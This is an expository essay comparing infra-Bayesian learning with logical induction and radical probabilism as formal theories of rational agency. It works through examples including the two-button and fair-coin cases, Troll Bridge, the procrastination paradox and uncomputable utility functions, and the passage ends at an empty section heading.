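Suppose an agent watches a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern it could learn. They might record which programs eventually halt. The credal set for the rule that even bits are 0 constrains only those bits, so the infra-Bayesian agent will pay up to $1 for a $1 ticket on the next even bit being 0, and nothing for a ticket on an odd bit, whether the ticket bets on 0 or on 1.

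A logical inductor learns about the even bits through a trader that buys a share in "the next even bit is 0" whenever it costs less than 90 cents. The trader gains at least 10 cents on each purchase, so the price can be below 90 cents only finitely many times. Other traders do the same with thresholds closer to $1. None of them needs to trade on the odd bits, just as the credal set puts no constraint on them.

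However, the market must still set a price for the odd bits, say 50 cents. Someone who knew the odd bits could bet on the right value every time and make 50 cents a bit forever. The logical induction criterion allows this because no efficient trader knows those bits. The infra-Bayesian agent would refuse the bets and lose nothing, but it would also refuse a 40-cent ticket even if the odd bits came from a fair coin, which would make the ticket worth 50 cents on average.

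### The fair coin again

When the coin is fair, the Bayesian who considers only biases of 1/3 and 2/3 keeps switching between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. An infra-Bayesian can replace the two hypotheses with the single hypothesis that the chance of heads on each toss lies between 1/3 and 2/3, whatever happened before, so no run of heads can make it nearly certain of a false bias. A 50-cent ticket that pays $1 on heads then has a lower expectation of about −17 cents, as does the same ticket on tails, so the agent declines both.

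The interval has to apply to each toss separately. A Knightian mixture of the two original hypotheses would not be enough, because it contains only weighted averages of "the bias is always 1/3" and "the bias is always 2/3". Under each average, the proportion of heads is certain to approach either 1/3 or 2/3. With equal weights, for example, the first toss has a 1/2 chance of heads, but the chance of two heads in a row is 5/18, not 1/4 as for a fair coin. The mixture therefore excludes the true hypothesis that the coin is fair, so its lower expectations provide no guarantees.

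In a logical inductor, the two hypotheses might correspond to two traders, one valuing heads at 33 cents and the other at 67 cents. With only these two, the price could swing much as the Bayesian's probabilities do, because money would pass back and forth between them. But the market must also prevent exploitation by a trader that buys heads below 45 cents and sells it above 55. If the price is 67 cents, this trader sells tickets at that price and pays out an average of 50 cents on each. By keeping its bets small relative to its wealth, it would almost certainly make unlimited gains if the price strayed far outside its range infinitely often. Other traders do the same with narrower ranges, so the price tends to 50 cents.

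This comparison is slightly unfair to the other two agents. The logical inductor has a trader suited to a fair coin, while the Bayesian lacks the corresponding hypothesis. A Bayesian who used Laplace's rule would also settle at 1/2. The infra-Bayesian could also learn more if it had another hypothesis that limited the chance of heads to between 0.45 and 0.55. The worst-case expected profit from a 40-cent ticket on heads is −7 cents under the wide interval but +5 cents under the narrow one. An agent repeatedly offered this ticket must eventually buy it nearly every time to have low regret against the narrow model.

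### One useful model or every applicable one?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls infra-Bayesian learning a "one-winner type system". When several partial models apply, he says, only the most useful one converges to probability 1. A logical inductor learns all of them, in the sense that its prices violate each one only finitely many times.

Bayesian hypotheses compete because each has to predict everything. Suppose an agent's prior gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a sequence of bits. Under the first, the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. The second contains an obscure but correct rule for the odd bits, and is right about most of the even bits. After ten odd bits, the odds favour the second hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. It then gives the next even bit a 90% chance of being 1, and the agent gives nearly the same chance. The bit is 0, which reduces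 the odds to about 102 to 1, but four more odd bits multiply them by 16. The second hypothesis can repeat this mistake forever, so the agent never fully learns the rule for the even bits, even though half its prior was on a hypothesis containing that rule. In a market, a trader that specialises in even bits would profit from every such mistake, so the mistake could happen only finitely many times.

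Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified, but the agent still has a prior over those hypotheses. Suppose the bits now arrive in groups of three. Rule A is that the first bit of every group is 0, and rule B is that the second bit is 0. Before each group, the agent can buy a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the first bit is 0, a similar ticket on the second bit, or both. It sees all the bits whether or not it buys anything.

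Both rules are true, so buying both tickets earns 80 cents a group. But the model with rule A alone guarantees only 40 cents, since the ticket on the second bit might lose, and the same is true of rule B. An agent that earns 40 cents a group therefore has no regret against either model. The regret bounds that Appel and Kosoy published in 2025 compare the agent with each model separately, so they guarantee only about 40 cents here. To that extent, later results support Demski. The agent is sure to do about as well as the most useful true model guarantees, but it may not get the combined benefit of all the true models.

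An agent can do better than its guarantee, so the bounds alone do not show that it will ignore one of the rules. The decision rule can have that effect, though. Suppose the agent gives each model a weight of 1/2 and expects T groups. It could follow either of these plans:

- Buy both tickets, and stop buying either one when it first loses. Under each model, the worst case is 0.4T − 0.6 dollars, because the other ticket may lose once.
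- Buy only the ticket on rule A, and switch to rule B if A fails. The worst case is 0.4T under model A and 0.4T − 1 under model B, since a failure costs 60 cents and the agent misses the 40 cents it could have made from rule B.

The weighted value of the first plan is 0.4T − 0.6, and that of the second is 0.4T − 0.5, so the agent prefers the second plan. As long as rule A holds, it never buys the ticket on rule B, however often it sees rule B confirmed. This is the behaviour Demski describes, but it depends on the price. If the tickets cost 40 cents, the first plan is worth 0.6T − 0.4 and the second 0.6T − 0.5, so the agent exploits both rules.

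A designer can also add a third model on which both rules hold. This model is the intersection of the first two, treated as credal sets. Kosoy described intersection to AXRP as part of a logic of such sets. Intersection works like "and", while a Knightian mixture works like "or". Even if the third model has a weight of only 0.001, the agent prefers to buy both 60-cent tickets once T is at least 250.

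Twenty compatible rules give more than a million such combinations. Having this many adds little to the estimation error, but an agent that handled the models one at a time would need far more computation. Kosoy hoped that hypotheses written in her logic might be easier to compute with than ordinary logical formulas, though in 2021 she had proved nothing about this.

A logical inductor does not need a separate trader for each combination. Its prices become consistent with the logical relations between sentences, so if the prices of "the first bit is 0" and "the second bit is 0" both tend to $1, the price of "both bits are 0" does too. Demski is therefore right about an infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class lacks the relevant combinations, but the limitation comes from the choice of hypotheses and prices rather than from credal sets themselves.

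He also asks whether an infra-Bayesian agent might oscillate between models, as the Bayesian does with the coin. The regret bounds do not rule this out, because they limit only how much reward the agent loses. The agent could keep switching between two models forever if both led to equally good actions.

### Regret or exploitability?

The agent with two buttons from the previous section makes bad decisions even though no trader can exploit its market. It never presses the better button because it underestimates that button's value, and this leaves it about 400 worse off over 1,000 days.

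In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Kosoy questions the standard itself, asking why it should matter that a trader could have profited from a trade that the environment and the agent's utility function make impossible. She thinks that good beliefs matter because they lead to good actions, so a standard for beliefs should follow from a standard for actions, such as regret.

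Demski agrees that this is a weakness and says he would welcome a formal connection to more practical criteria. He defends Dutch book arguments as very productive, since they have yielded properties that seem desirable for other reasons. The standard also describes a wide range of rational changes of belief without specifying how the agent arrives at them. One can argue for a further constraint by finding a trader that enforces it. He suggests that he might be able to defend radical probabilism without Dutch books, but does not do so there.

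Kosoy's argument is stronger where decisions are concerned. Resistance to traders often brings good properties, which is evidence that the standard is useful, but the two-button example shows that it isn't sufficient. Calibration can also be justified without a bookie, because an agent that gives 80% to events that happen 90% of the time will sometimes choose the wrong action as a result.

But regret does not measure the accuracy of beliefs that do not affect the agent's reward. An agent rewarded only for timing traffic lights could have no regret while being badly wrong about prime numbers, and this would matter if someone later asked it to break a code. A logical inductor eventually prices theorems about primes correctly, even if nobody has found a use for them. Its guarantee also does not require a true model of the environment or the assumption that mistakes are reversible. The regret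 bounds require both, but they limit the agent's losses after a definite number of rounds, which logical induction does not.

### Troll Bridge

The two standards conflict in Troll Bridge, a decision problem about an agent that reasons about its own proofs. The post *Troll Bridge* credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. The agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being on the bridge when it explodes −10, and staying off 0.

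In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a more abstract version. One action yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the other always yields 5.

The agent on the bridge looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, my utility is u" and takes the action with the highest proven utility. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". The agent can prove S as follows.

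1. Suppose S is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing gives a better result, such as 10. Arithmetic can also verify that the agent crosses, by following its program step by step.
3. Arithmetic therefore proves that the agent's utility is both −10 and 10, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the utility really is −10. So if S is provable, S is true.
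5. Löb's theorem states that if arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S. The argument so far uses only arithmetic, so S is provable.

The agent finds the proof, compares −10 with 0, and stays off the bridge. S is then trivially true, because an "if" statement in this logic is true whenever its first part is false. The agent never sees evidence that it could have crossed safely.

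This agent's decision is defensible, because the agent acts only on proofs and cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent. Its reasoning is harder to defend, because it treats crossing as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

### An agent that weighs risks

The result is stranger for an agent that uses probabilities. An agent that gave the explosion a 1% chance would ordinarily value crossing at 0.99 · 10 − 0.01 · 10 = 9.8 and cross. Now suppose the agent respects logic, which in this version means it gives probability 0 to anything it can refute. For simplicity, suppose also that it can find any proof that exists.

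The agent calculates its expected utility conditional on crossing, which is undefined if crossing has probability 0. Its designers therefore add a "chicken rule", which makes the agent take any action it gives probability 0. If arithmetic is consistent, the agent is then never certain that it will not take an action. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

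Suppose again that S is provable. The agent is then certain that crossing would give −10, so it prefers not to cross. If it crosses anyway, it can only be because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if S is provable, S is true, and by Löb's theorem S is provable. The agent therefore refuses to cross, however unlikely it initially thought an explosion was. Even if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10, the agent would give up a safe crossing worth 10 to avoid that loss.

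According to *Troll Bridge*, the argument applies even if the agent does not know every theorem, as long as it eventually finds and accepts this proof. An LIDT agent that sometimes explores at random could cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each time, then find the proof and stop crossing. The post asserts this result without proving it.

A commenter on the post finds the reasoning sane, at least for the agent that acts only on proofs. If crossing would show that the agent is inconsistent, it has a good reason not to cross. A reply compares this to a chess player who can sacrifice a queen and force checkmate in four moves. The player thinks that only bad players put their queen in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so decides against the sacrifice. The player treats the move as evidence of incompetence before working out whether it is a good move. According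 to the reply, the proof-based agent may have an excuse, but the probabilistic agent does not, because it could have crossed as a calculated risk.

### Does an agent need to respect logic?

Demski gives two equivalent definitions of respecting logic. An agent can give probability 1 to whatever it can prove, or probability 0 to whatever it can refute. The two differ only if the proof system is inconsistent, because every sentence is then both provable and refutable. The first rule would give every sentence probability 1, and the second would give every sentence probability 0.

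A looser connection between proofs and probabilities might stop the argument and let the agent cross. But Demski considers this unprincipled, because traders can generally profit from an agent that ignores proofs. A tighter connection is therefore better by the standard of exploitability, but here it makes the agent's decisions worse. He would prefer to separate the agent's estimate of what crossing would cause from its expectation conditional on crossing. The two would agree in real situations but could differ inside the hypothetical argument, where the agent could still expect 10 from crossing despite a proof of −10. He had not worked out how to build such an agent.

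The problem is hard even to pose for an agent that learns only from rewards. A troll could blow up the bridge whenever such an agent crossed as an experiment, but an agent that initially believed the bridge was safe would keep crossing and earning 10. Its success depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the argument from Löb's theorem defeats an agent whatever it initially believes. The troll could also punish any crossing that lacked a record of past success, but then no agent could build up such a record, so refusing to cross would be sensible.

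Demski puts infra-Bayesianism in the same position. Its hypotheses constrain what the agent may observe, but the theory does not require the agent to treat a proof about its own actions as decisive, so it leaves the puzzle about logical reasoning unaddressed. He says that the theory does not respect logic in the relevant sense, and that it is unclear how to make it do so.

Kosoy asked Demski for a specific toy scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail because it did not respect logic. Demski replied that he had none and was not claiming that such an agent would fail. He thinks it quite plausible that the agent would handle Troll Bridge well by discarding any model that did badly there. He objects that this would not explain how to reason correctly. He argues that a highly capable agent presumably does some logical reasoning internally, even if its learning algorithm never mentions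 logic, and that one would still want to know how that reasoning avoids the trap.

Without a case where infra-Bayesian agents fail, Troll Bridge is no evidence that they make worse decisions. If anything, it is a warning about LIDT, whose use of proofs causes the problem. Demski's complaint is stronger if the aim is to understand agents that reason about their own programs, because a learning algorithm can perform well without our understanding why. Kosoy suggested studying the problem with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of provability, but said she did not know what the result would be.

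## Can an agent rationally pursue values it cannot compute?

An LIDT agent needs an expected value for its utility but never has to calculate the utility itself. Demski thinks infra-Bayesianism should allow the same freedom, because its main theorems restrict the utility functions an agent may have. In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he asks Kosoy whether agents can sensibly pursue "Δ2 objectives", meaning limit-computable goals.

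A function is computable if a program can take any input, work out the function's value to any accuracy requested, and stop. It is limit-computable if a program can make an endless series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, even if we may never know when they have settled. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by starting with "no", running the other program, and changing the guess to "yes" if it halts. The guess changes at most once, but as long as it is "no", it might still change.

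### Three cases

An agent's utility may depend on an unsolved mathematical problem. Suppose an agent must fund one of two projects, where the first is useful only if the twin prime conjecture is true and the second only if it is false. This utility function is technically computable. One short program gives the first project a score of 1 and the second 0, another does the reverse, and one of the two is correct, but the agent doesn't know which.

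The difficulty is greater if there are infinitely many questions. Suppose the agent names a program every day, and on day n it receives utility 2^(−n) if that program ever halts. No single program can calculate this utility for every possible history, since it could then be used to determine which programs halt.

Utility may also depend on an infinite history, even if the agent can see everything that happens each day. In Demski's example, the agent can press a button on any day. It gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does.

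Finally, an agent may have no utility function. Someone might have a definite opinion about how good it would be to move to the coast, and revise it after thinking about the weather, without ever scoring a complete description of the world. Such a person has expected values for propositions but may have no underlying utility function from which to calculate them.

### Why a computable utility must be continuous

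We can write the button history as a string of 0s, with a 1 on the day the agent presses. A program reading the string can output 10 when it finds a 1. If the string contains only 0s, the utility is −10, so a program that computes the utility to within 1 must at some point stop and output a number between −11 and −9. By then it has read only finitely many digits, say the first 1,000. It would give the same output for a string whose first 1 is in position 1,001, but the utility of that history is 10. So no program can compute the utility to within 1 for every history.

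The same reasoning applies to any computable function of an infinite history. If the program stops after reading N digits, it gives the same output for all histories that share those digits, so their true values must be close together, as continuity requires. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* measures the distance between two histories as γ^t, where t is the time at which they first differ and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A utility function is continuous if histories that are close enough by this measure have utilities as close as one likes.

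However, a continuous utility function can be uncomputable. No program can compute the utility in the program-naming example, even though it is continuous. Two histories that agree for the first ten days, for instance, can differ in utility by at most 2^(−10), the total value of all later days.

| Utility | Computable? | Limit-computable? | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total of visible rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
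| Naming programs that halt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressing the button on some day | No | Yes | No |

The button utility is limit-computable because a program can guess −10 until it sees a 1 and then switch to 10.

### The procrastination paradox

On any given day, the agent loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow to press the button. If it reasons this way every day, it never presses the button and gets −10. This is the procrastination paradox. It was originally a point about logic, that an agent that has its own source code may still be unable to work out whether it will ever press the button.

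In this version, the agent can earn the maximum of 10 by pressing today. The problem is harder if waiting increases the reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent that first presses on day t earns 1 − 1/t. Pressing on day 10 earns 0.9, and pressing on day 100 earns 0.99. No policy is optimal, because pressing a day later would always earn more, but an agent that never presses earns nothing.

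Discounting removes the problem by changing the goal. If pressing on day t were worth 10 · 0.99^t and never pressing were worth 0, the utility would be continuous and the agent should press at once. But pressing on day 1,000 would then be worth about 0.0004, hardly better than never pressing, and someone who only wants the button pressed eventually would not value it so little.

### What infra-Bayesian theorems require

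If there are finitely many actions and observations, the infinite histories form a compact space, so every infinite sequence of histories has a subsequence that converges to some history. The deterministic policies also form a compact space. A continuous function on a compact space has a maximum and a minimum. Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism uses this fact to show that the worst case over a credal set exists, and then that some policy has the best worst case.

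These results require continuity but not computability. An optimal policy therefore exists for an infra-Bayesian agent that wants to name programs that halt, although there may be no way to find it.

The argument fails for the button. The policy "press on day n" agrees with "never press" for the first n − 1 days, so these policies converge to never pressing as n grows. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the values of these policies rise towards 1, but never pressing has value 0. Kosoy finds discontinuous utility functions "strange and poorly motivated", partly because an optimal policy may not exist.

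Demski replies that an agent could aim for a bounded loss instead, which seems a good answer to that particular objection. Pressing on day 100 earns within 0.01 of the upper limit, and regret against that limit is well defined even though no policy reaches it.

A discontinuous utility also causes a problem for the agent's beliefs that is harder to fix. Suppose a reliable colleague has promised to press the button on some day, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. The natural hypothesis contains every distribution under which the colleague is certain to press eventually. But a credal set must be closed, and pressing on day n converges to never pressing as n grows, so the set must also include the distribution under which the colleague never presses. Adding such limit points does not change the lower expectation of a continuous utility, but it reduces the lower expectation of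 the button utility from 10 to −10.

The agent can avoid this by believing something more specific, such as that the colleague will press within 1,000 days, or that the chance of no press by day n is at most 1/n. Both beliefs correspond to closed sets that exclude never pressing. But a credal set cannot express certainty that the colleague will press together with complete ignorance of when.

### Values without complete worlds

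Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that the restriction to computable utilities comes from a mistaken picture of preference, which he calls reductive utility. On this picture, each possible world is a complete physical state of the universe, and a utility function assigns each world a number that a program can compute. An agent that cares about beauty would then need a utility function that could detect beauty in an arrangement of particles.

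Demski's alternative is the framework of Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which probabilities and values both attach to propositions. Broome describes it as "radically different" from the version of expected utility theory due to Leonard Savage, in which utility attaches to outcomes that settle everything the agent cares about. Write V(A) for the value of a proposition A, meaning how good the agent expects things to be if A is true. For any B, the Jeffrey–Bolker values must satisfy

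V(A) = P(B | A) · V(A and B) + P(not B | A) · V(A and not B)

wherever these conditional probabilities and values exist. For example, if moving to the coast is worth 10 with good weather and 0 with bad weather, and the chance of good weather is 0.6, then moving to the coast is worth 6. The person could go on to divide "coast and good weather" according to whether the neighbours are friendly, and then divide it again. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that one can always divide further, so the agent never arrives at a complete world. The formula requires the values at each level to agree with one another, but it does not require any level to come first.

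Under this view, an agent can have computable expectations for an uncomputable goal. Suppose it gives probability 1/4 to first pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Initially the expected utility is 0. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is

1 / (1 + 2^n)

After three days this is 1/9, and the expected utility is about −7.8. Pressing today is always worth 10, so an agent with these beliefs would press at once. The agent can do every step of this calculation, even though no program can compute the utility of an arbitrary infinite history.

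A reader of Demski's essay objected that Demski had described the world awkwardly. If the only two possibilities are "the agent presses at some time" and "it never presses", the utility function is trivial to compute. Demski answered that the agent only observes whether it has pressed so far, so two possibilities are too few to represent what it sees. The agent might also care about how each day went.

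Kosoy raises a more serious objection in her review of the essay, where she asks how often the expectations would be computable when the utility is not. Suppose someone picks a random program by tossing coins, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. One can compute the probability of what happens over any finite number of days by running the possible programs for that long. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. A computable belief about daily events therefore doesn't always give the agent a computable expected utility.

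Logical induction offers a partial answer. A logical inductor can compute its expectations every day, though they need not approach the truth if the axioms leave the relevant sentences undecided. Demski wants the agent's expectations to be coherent over time, which they can be without being right, and Kosoy wants to know what good that coherence does. In her view, a complete theory would specify the language of the propositions and how the agent updates their values, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* only sketches these parts.

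Demski later acknowledged that the essay had set up a false dichotomy. An agent can assign values to propositions without having any uncomputable goals, and an agent can also have an uncomputable utility function over complete worlds. Demski still thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker framework makes uncomputable goals look less strange and allows a wider range of agents whose values a program could compute, though he has not proved this in detail.

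### Does an LIDT agent press the button?

In the discussion with Kosoy, Demski argues informally that an LIDT agent eventually presses the button if its logic is sound, meaning that its axioms prove only true statements. Rescale the utility to 1 for pressing on some day and 0 for never pressing. Let B be the sentence "the agent presses on some day". On day n, the agent compares

v_n = P_n(B | the agent presses today)

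w_n = P_n(B | the agent waits today)

His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the agent never presses. Then w_n is at least as high as v_n every day.
2. Pressing today makes B true, so v_n tends to 1.
3. Therefore w_n must also tend to 1.
4. The agent always waits, and a logical inductor learns to predict this, so w_n gets arbitrarily close to the price of B.
5. Since B is false, sound axioms cannot prove it, so its price tends to something below 1.
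6. Steps 3 to 5 contradict each other, so the agent must press on some day.

Steps 4 and 5 are well supported. For each day, running the agent's program proves that it waits, and logical inductors recognise such patterns in advance. Step 5 follows from the theorem about limiting prices. Soundness matters because if the axioms wrongly proved B, its price would go to 1, and the agent could wait forever, confident that it would press later.

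Step 2 is the weak point because it concerns an action the agent never takes, such as pressing the better button in the two-button example. If "the agent presses today" costs 0.1 cents and "the agent presses today, and B" costs 0.01 cents, v_n is again only 0.1.

In the earlier example, the trader made money only if the agent pressed the button that it was avoiding. Here, a trader can profit without any risk, because it is a theorem that pressing today implies B. The trader sells 1,000 shares in "the agent presses today" for a total of $1 and buys 1,000 shares in "the agent presses today, and B" for a total of 10 cents. Once the deductive process has published the theorem, the two kinds of share are worth the same in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 90 cents whether or not the agent presses.

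This supports step 2 but does not prove it. As the price of "the agent presses today" falls, the trader must buy and sell more shares to make the same profit, and an efficient program only has time to write numbers of limited length. If the price fell fast enough, the mistake might persist. If the price were exactly zero, v_n would be undefined as a ratio, and LIDT would need an extra convention to specify what the agent does. The argument looks repairable for the simple button, but the repair would have to handle both cases, and it still would not establish how long the agent might wait.

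Kosoy said she would be interested in a rigorous theorem about LIDT and problems like procrastination. Demski did not give one in that discussion, and none seems to have appeared since.

### When waiting has a point

Demski's essay warns that an agent based on logical induction could "totally procrastinate forever" if waiting had some real benefit. For example, suppose pressing a button is worth 1 after a certain program halts and 0.5 before then, while never pressing it is worth 0. The program will run forever, but the agent's axioms cannot prove this, so the agent could keep waiting and get 0.

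The logical induction criterion allows the price of "the program halts" to settle at 60 cents. If the agent is nearly sure that it would press once the program halted, it values waiting at about 0.6 or more and pressing now at 0.5. So it waits every day and ends up with nothing. No trader can correct the price, because the deductive process never refutes the sentence.

If the program keeps running, an ordinary Bayesian who gave some probability to its never halting will eventually press and take the 0.5. The Bayesian's probability that the program halts is the sum of its probabilities for each possible number of steps. As the program runs, the Bayesian rules out one number after another, so its probability that the program will ever halt tends to zero. In a logical inductor, the price of "the program halts after some number of steps" can stay at 60 cents even though the price of "the program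 halts after exactly k steps" tends to zero for every k.

Demski compares this with believing in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but consistent with the usual axioms. In a plausible world, such a number may be the time at which the program halts. The agent's belief is coherent, but the agent gains nothing by waiting for a nonstandard day.

In the later discussion, Demski was more optimistic. He thought an agent that placed a very high value on pressing would fail only if it were confident of pressing eventually and always had something better to do meanwhile, and he suggested it might be possible to rule this out. The program shows that a single unresolved question can keep an agent waiting when the benefit of delay is large. To rule out such failures, one would need to restrict the rewards for delay or require more of the agent's beliefs than logical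 induction does.

### Approximating values from below

Wyeth and Hutter consider uncomputable values for AIXI, the idealised agent whose prior covers every computable environment. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. For instance, a hypothesis may give probability 0.5 to histories that start with 0, but 0.2 to those that start with 00 and 0.2 to those that start with 01, which leaves 0.1 unassigned.

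One common interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. The hypothesis then corresponds to a credal set, which contains a probability distribution for every way of dividing the missing 0.1 among the possible continuations. They evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set, using the Choquet integral.

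Suppose every history starting with 00 has utility 1 and every history starting with 01 has utility 0.5. In the worst case, the missing 0.1 all goes to 01, and this branch contributes 0.2 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.35 to the expected utility. If the missing 0.1 meant death, with a utility of 0, the branch would contribute 0.3. The two interpretations give the same value for the standard AIXI agent, whose rewards are never negative and may be zero, because the worst that can happen after the predictions stop is that the agent receives no more reward, which has the same value as death.

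The main result about computability concerns functions that a program can approximate from below, meaning that its guesses only rise and they converge to the correct value. If the utility function is continuous, and both it and the hypothesis's probabilities can be approximated from below, then so can the value of the best policy. This is no longer true in general if death replaces the worst case and rewards can be negative.

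The program-naming utility meets the theorem's conditions. It can be approximated from below by running all the programs that the agent has named and adding 2^(−n) whenever the program from day n halts. The theorem therefore covers at least some values that no agent can compute, for agents that use a worst-case rule like that of infra-Bayesianism. The theorem excludes the button utility because it is discontinuous, although it can also be approximated from below.

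This does not make such an agent practical. The agent cannot tell how much further its rising estimate of a policy's value will rise, so it may not know which of two policies is better. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result does not directly improve on the existing approximations to AIXI, which are limit-computable. They also acknowledge that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify judging a policy by its worst case.

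### Are human values like this?

Kosoy leans towards finitism or constructivism, philosophies of mathematics whose proponents are wary of claims about completed infinities. She is sceptical of utility functions that contain unbounded quantifiers, such as "there is some day, however late, on which the agent presses". She also doubts that researchers should start with the more general theory, since they do not yet fully understand agents with computable utilities.

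Demski replies that people can describe such a preference and reason about it, so it would be rash to rule it out. He is partly concerned about machines that learn what people want. He questions whether someone who is confident that goals with unbounded quantifiers make no sense should be confident enough to build a machine that cannot recognise such a goal in a person.

Kosoy agrees to the extent that one can model the preference rigorously, but she trusts general theories of rationality more than detailed claims about human values. If the best theory of rationality turned out to restrict utility functions, she would try to describe human values within those limits. She says a theory that kept all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism while allowing a wider class of utilities would convince her. Demski concedes that logical induction is not such a theory, though he suspects a broader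 one exists.

They also disagree about what human values are. Demski suggests thinking of them as the endpoint of philosophical deliberation. People revise their views about what matters, often for reasons they could not have predicted, and the revisions may eventually settle. If they do, the process gives a limit-computable answer. That answer might also have a simple, computable description, but he sees no reason to assume it does. Kosoy finds some appeal in this, but can just as easily imagine that human values are more or less fixed and that philosophical deliberation is a "show" people put on for strategic reasons. She can picture herself as having a definite utility function, apart from discounting the future inconsistently.

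Demski's account of deliberation seems to give the better reason for taking uncomputable values seriously, since it doesn't depend on anyone caring about buttons. But it supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from the button. Suppose deliberation would eventually settle whether some kind of experience is good, and an agent wants as much of the good kind as possible, with later years counting for less. Its utility depends on a fact that it may never be able to verify, but is still continuous, so the theorem that an infra-Bayesian agent has an optimal policy would still apply. However, the agent could not calculate that policy or observe how much utility it has earned. The regret bounds for learning agents assume that the agent can work out its reward from its action and observation, so they would not apply to it as they stand.

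## Can the two be combined in one theory?

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski says the two theories are plausibly "two orthogonal dimensions of generalization for rationality", and that the eventual aim should be to generalise in both. Infra-Bayesianism changes what a state of belief is, while radical probabilism changes how one state of belief may follow another.

| | A fixed rule gives the new beliefs | Beliefs may change fluidly |
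|---|---|---|
| One distribution | Standard Bayesianism | Radical probabilism |
| A set of distributions | Infra-Bayesianism | No worked-out theory |

Jeffrey's own sets of probability functions are a precedent for the last cell, but they come with no guarantee about reward. Demski warned at the top of his post that he had not yet worked out a detailed theory of the kind he suggested.

A theory that filled the last cell would allow hypotheses that leave most of the world unspecified, as credal sets do. An agent using it could revise its beliefs by thinking longer as well as by observing. The theory would also limit how much reward the agent loses, which logical induction does not do.

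One can argue for fluid change without mentioning logical induction. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, prefers a non-rigid update when someone who learns that E is true also changes their mind about what makes it true. For example, a person who sees Anna unlock the door learns that somebody in the office has a key, and their probability that Anna has one, given that somebody does, goes up. A Bayesian can answer that the person has learned something more specific than "somebody has a key". Yablo's replacement for Bayes' rule is still a rule, so it allows less freedom than Demski wants.

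Demski wants both generalisations partly because of the problem of learning what a person values. Nobody can write down a list of hypotheses that is sure to contain the person's exact preferences, but someone may be able to state some constraints that the preferences satisfy, and infra-Bayesianism can use those constraints. He thinks radical probabilism better describes how the preferences change as the person deliberates.

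### Treating a program's output as an observation

Kosoy thinks that infra-Bayesianism can already accommodate radical probabilism through Turing reinforcement learning, which she proposed in 2019. The agent has a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time, and it treats the output as an observation. Its prior includes the assumption that computations give consistent answers. Its hypotheses can use programs to describe parts of the world. For example, one hypothesis might be that some physical process behaves exactly as a certain program does.

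Suppose the scientist waiting for the eclipse has a program that will work out some difficult consequences of her theory. It will output 1 or 0, and she thinks the two equally likely. Her joint probabilities for the program and the eclipse are as follows:

| | Theory true, light bends | Theory false, light bends | Light goes straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Output 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
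| Total | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If the program outputs 1, Bayes' rule removes the second row and doubles the first, which leaves 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Her probability for the theory, given that the light bends, rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the program outputs 0, that probability falls to 0.2. Someone who could see only her beliefs about the eclipse would see this conditional probability change before the eclipse and call it a fluid update, but if they could also see her beliefs about the program, they would recognise an ordinary use of Bayes' rule.

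Kosoy relies here on the Bayesian redescription of fluid updates as responses to hidden evidence. In this case the redescription also helps the agent choose its new beliefs, because the evidence exists. The scientist ran the program and could have worked out beforehand how to respond to either output.

She does not have to assign probabilities to the outputs. If the chance of a 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, then until the program stops, her probability for the theory, given that the light bends, could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Kosoy describes the agent as having Knightian uncertainty about both the world and the result of the computation, with the two entangled.

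The proposal also gives an agent a reason to think before it acts. Suppose a lock responds to each input as a short program P₁ would, but P₁ takes an hour to run and the agent has only a minute. A much longer program P₂ gives the same outputs in a second. The agent would need many trials with the lock to learn directly that it follows P₂, because a long program has a low prior probability, but far fewer to learn that it follows P₁. In its spare time, the agent can run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. It can then use P₂ to open the lock.

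Kosoy suggested turning this example into a general requirement. An agent should be able to exploit any combination of a mathematical hypothesis and a physical one, provided it has run programs enough times for the complexity of the mathematical hypothesis and observed the world enough for the complexity of the physical one. She called the proposal half-baked at the time and had not worked out the details.

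### Demski's replies

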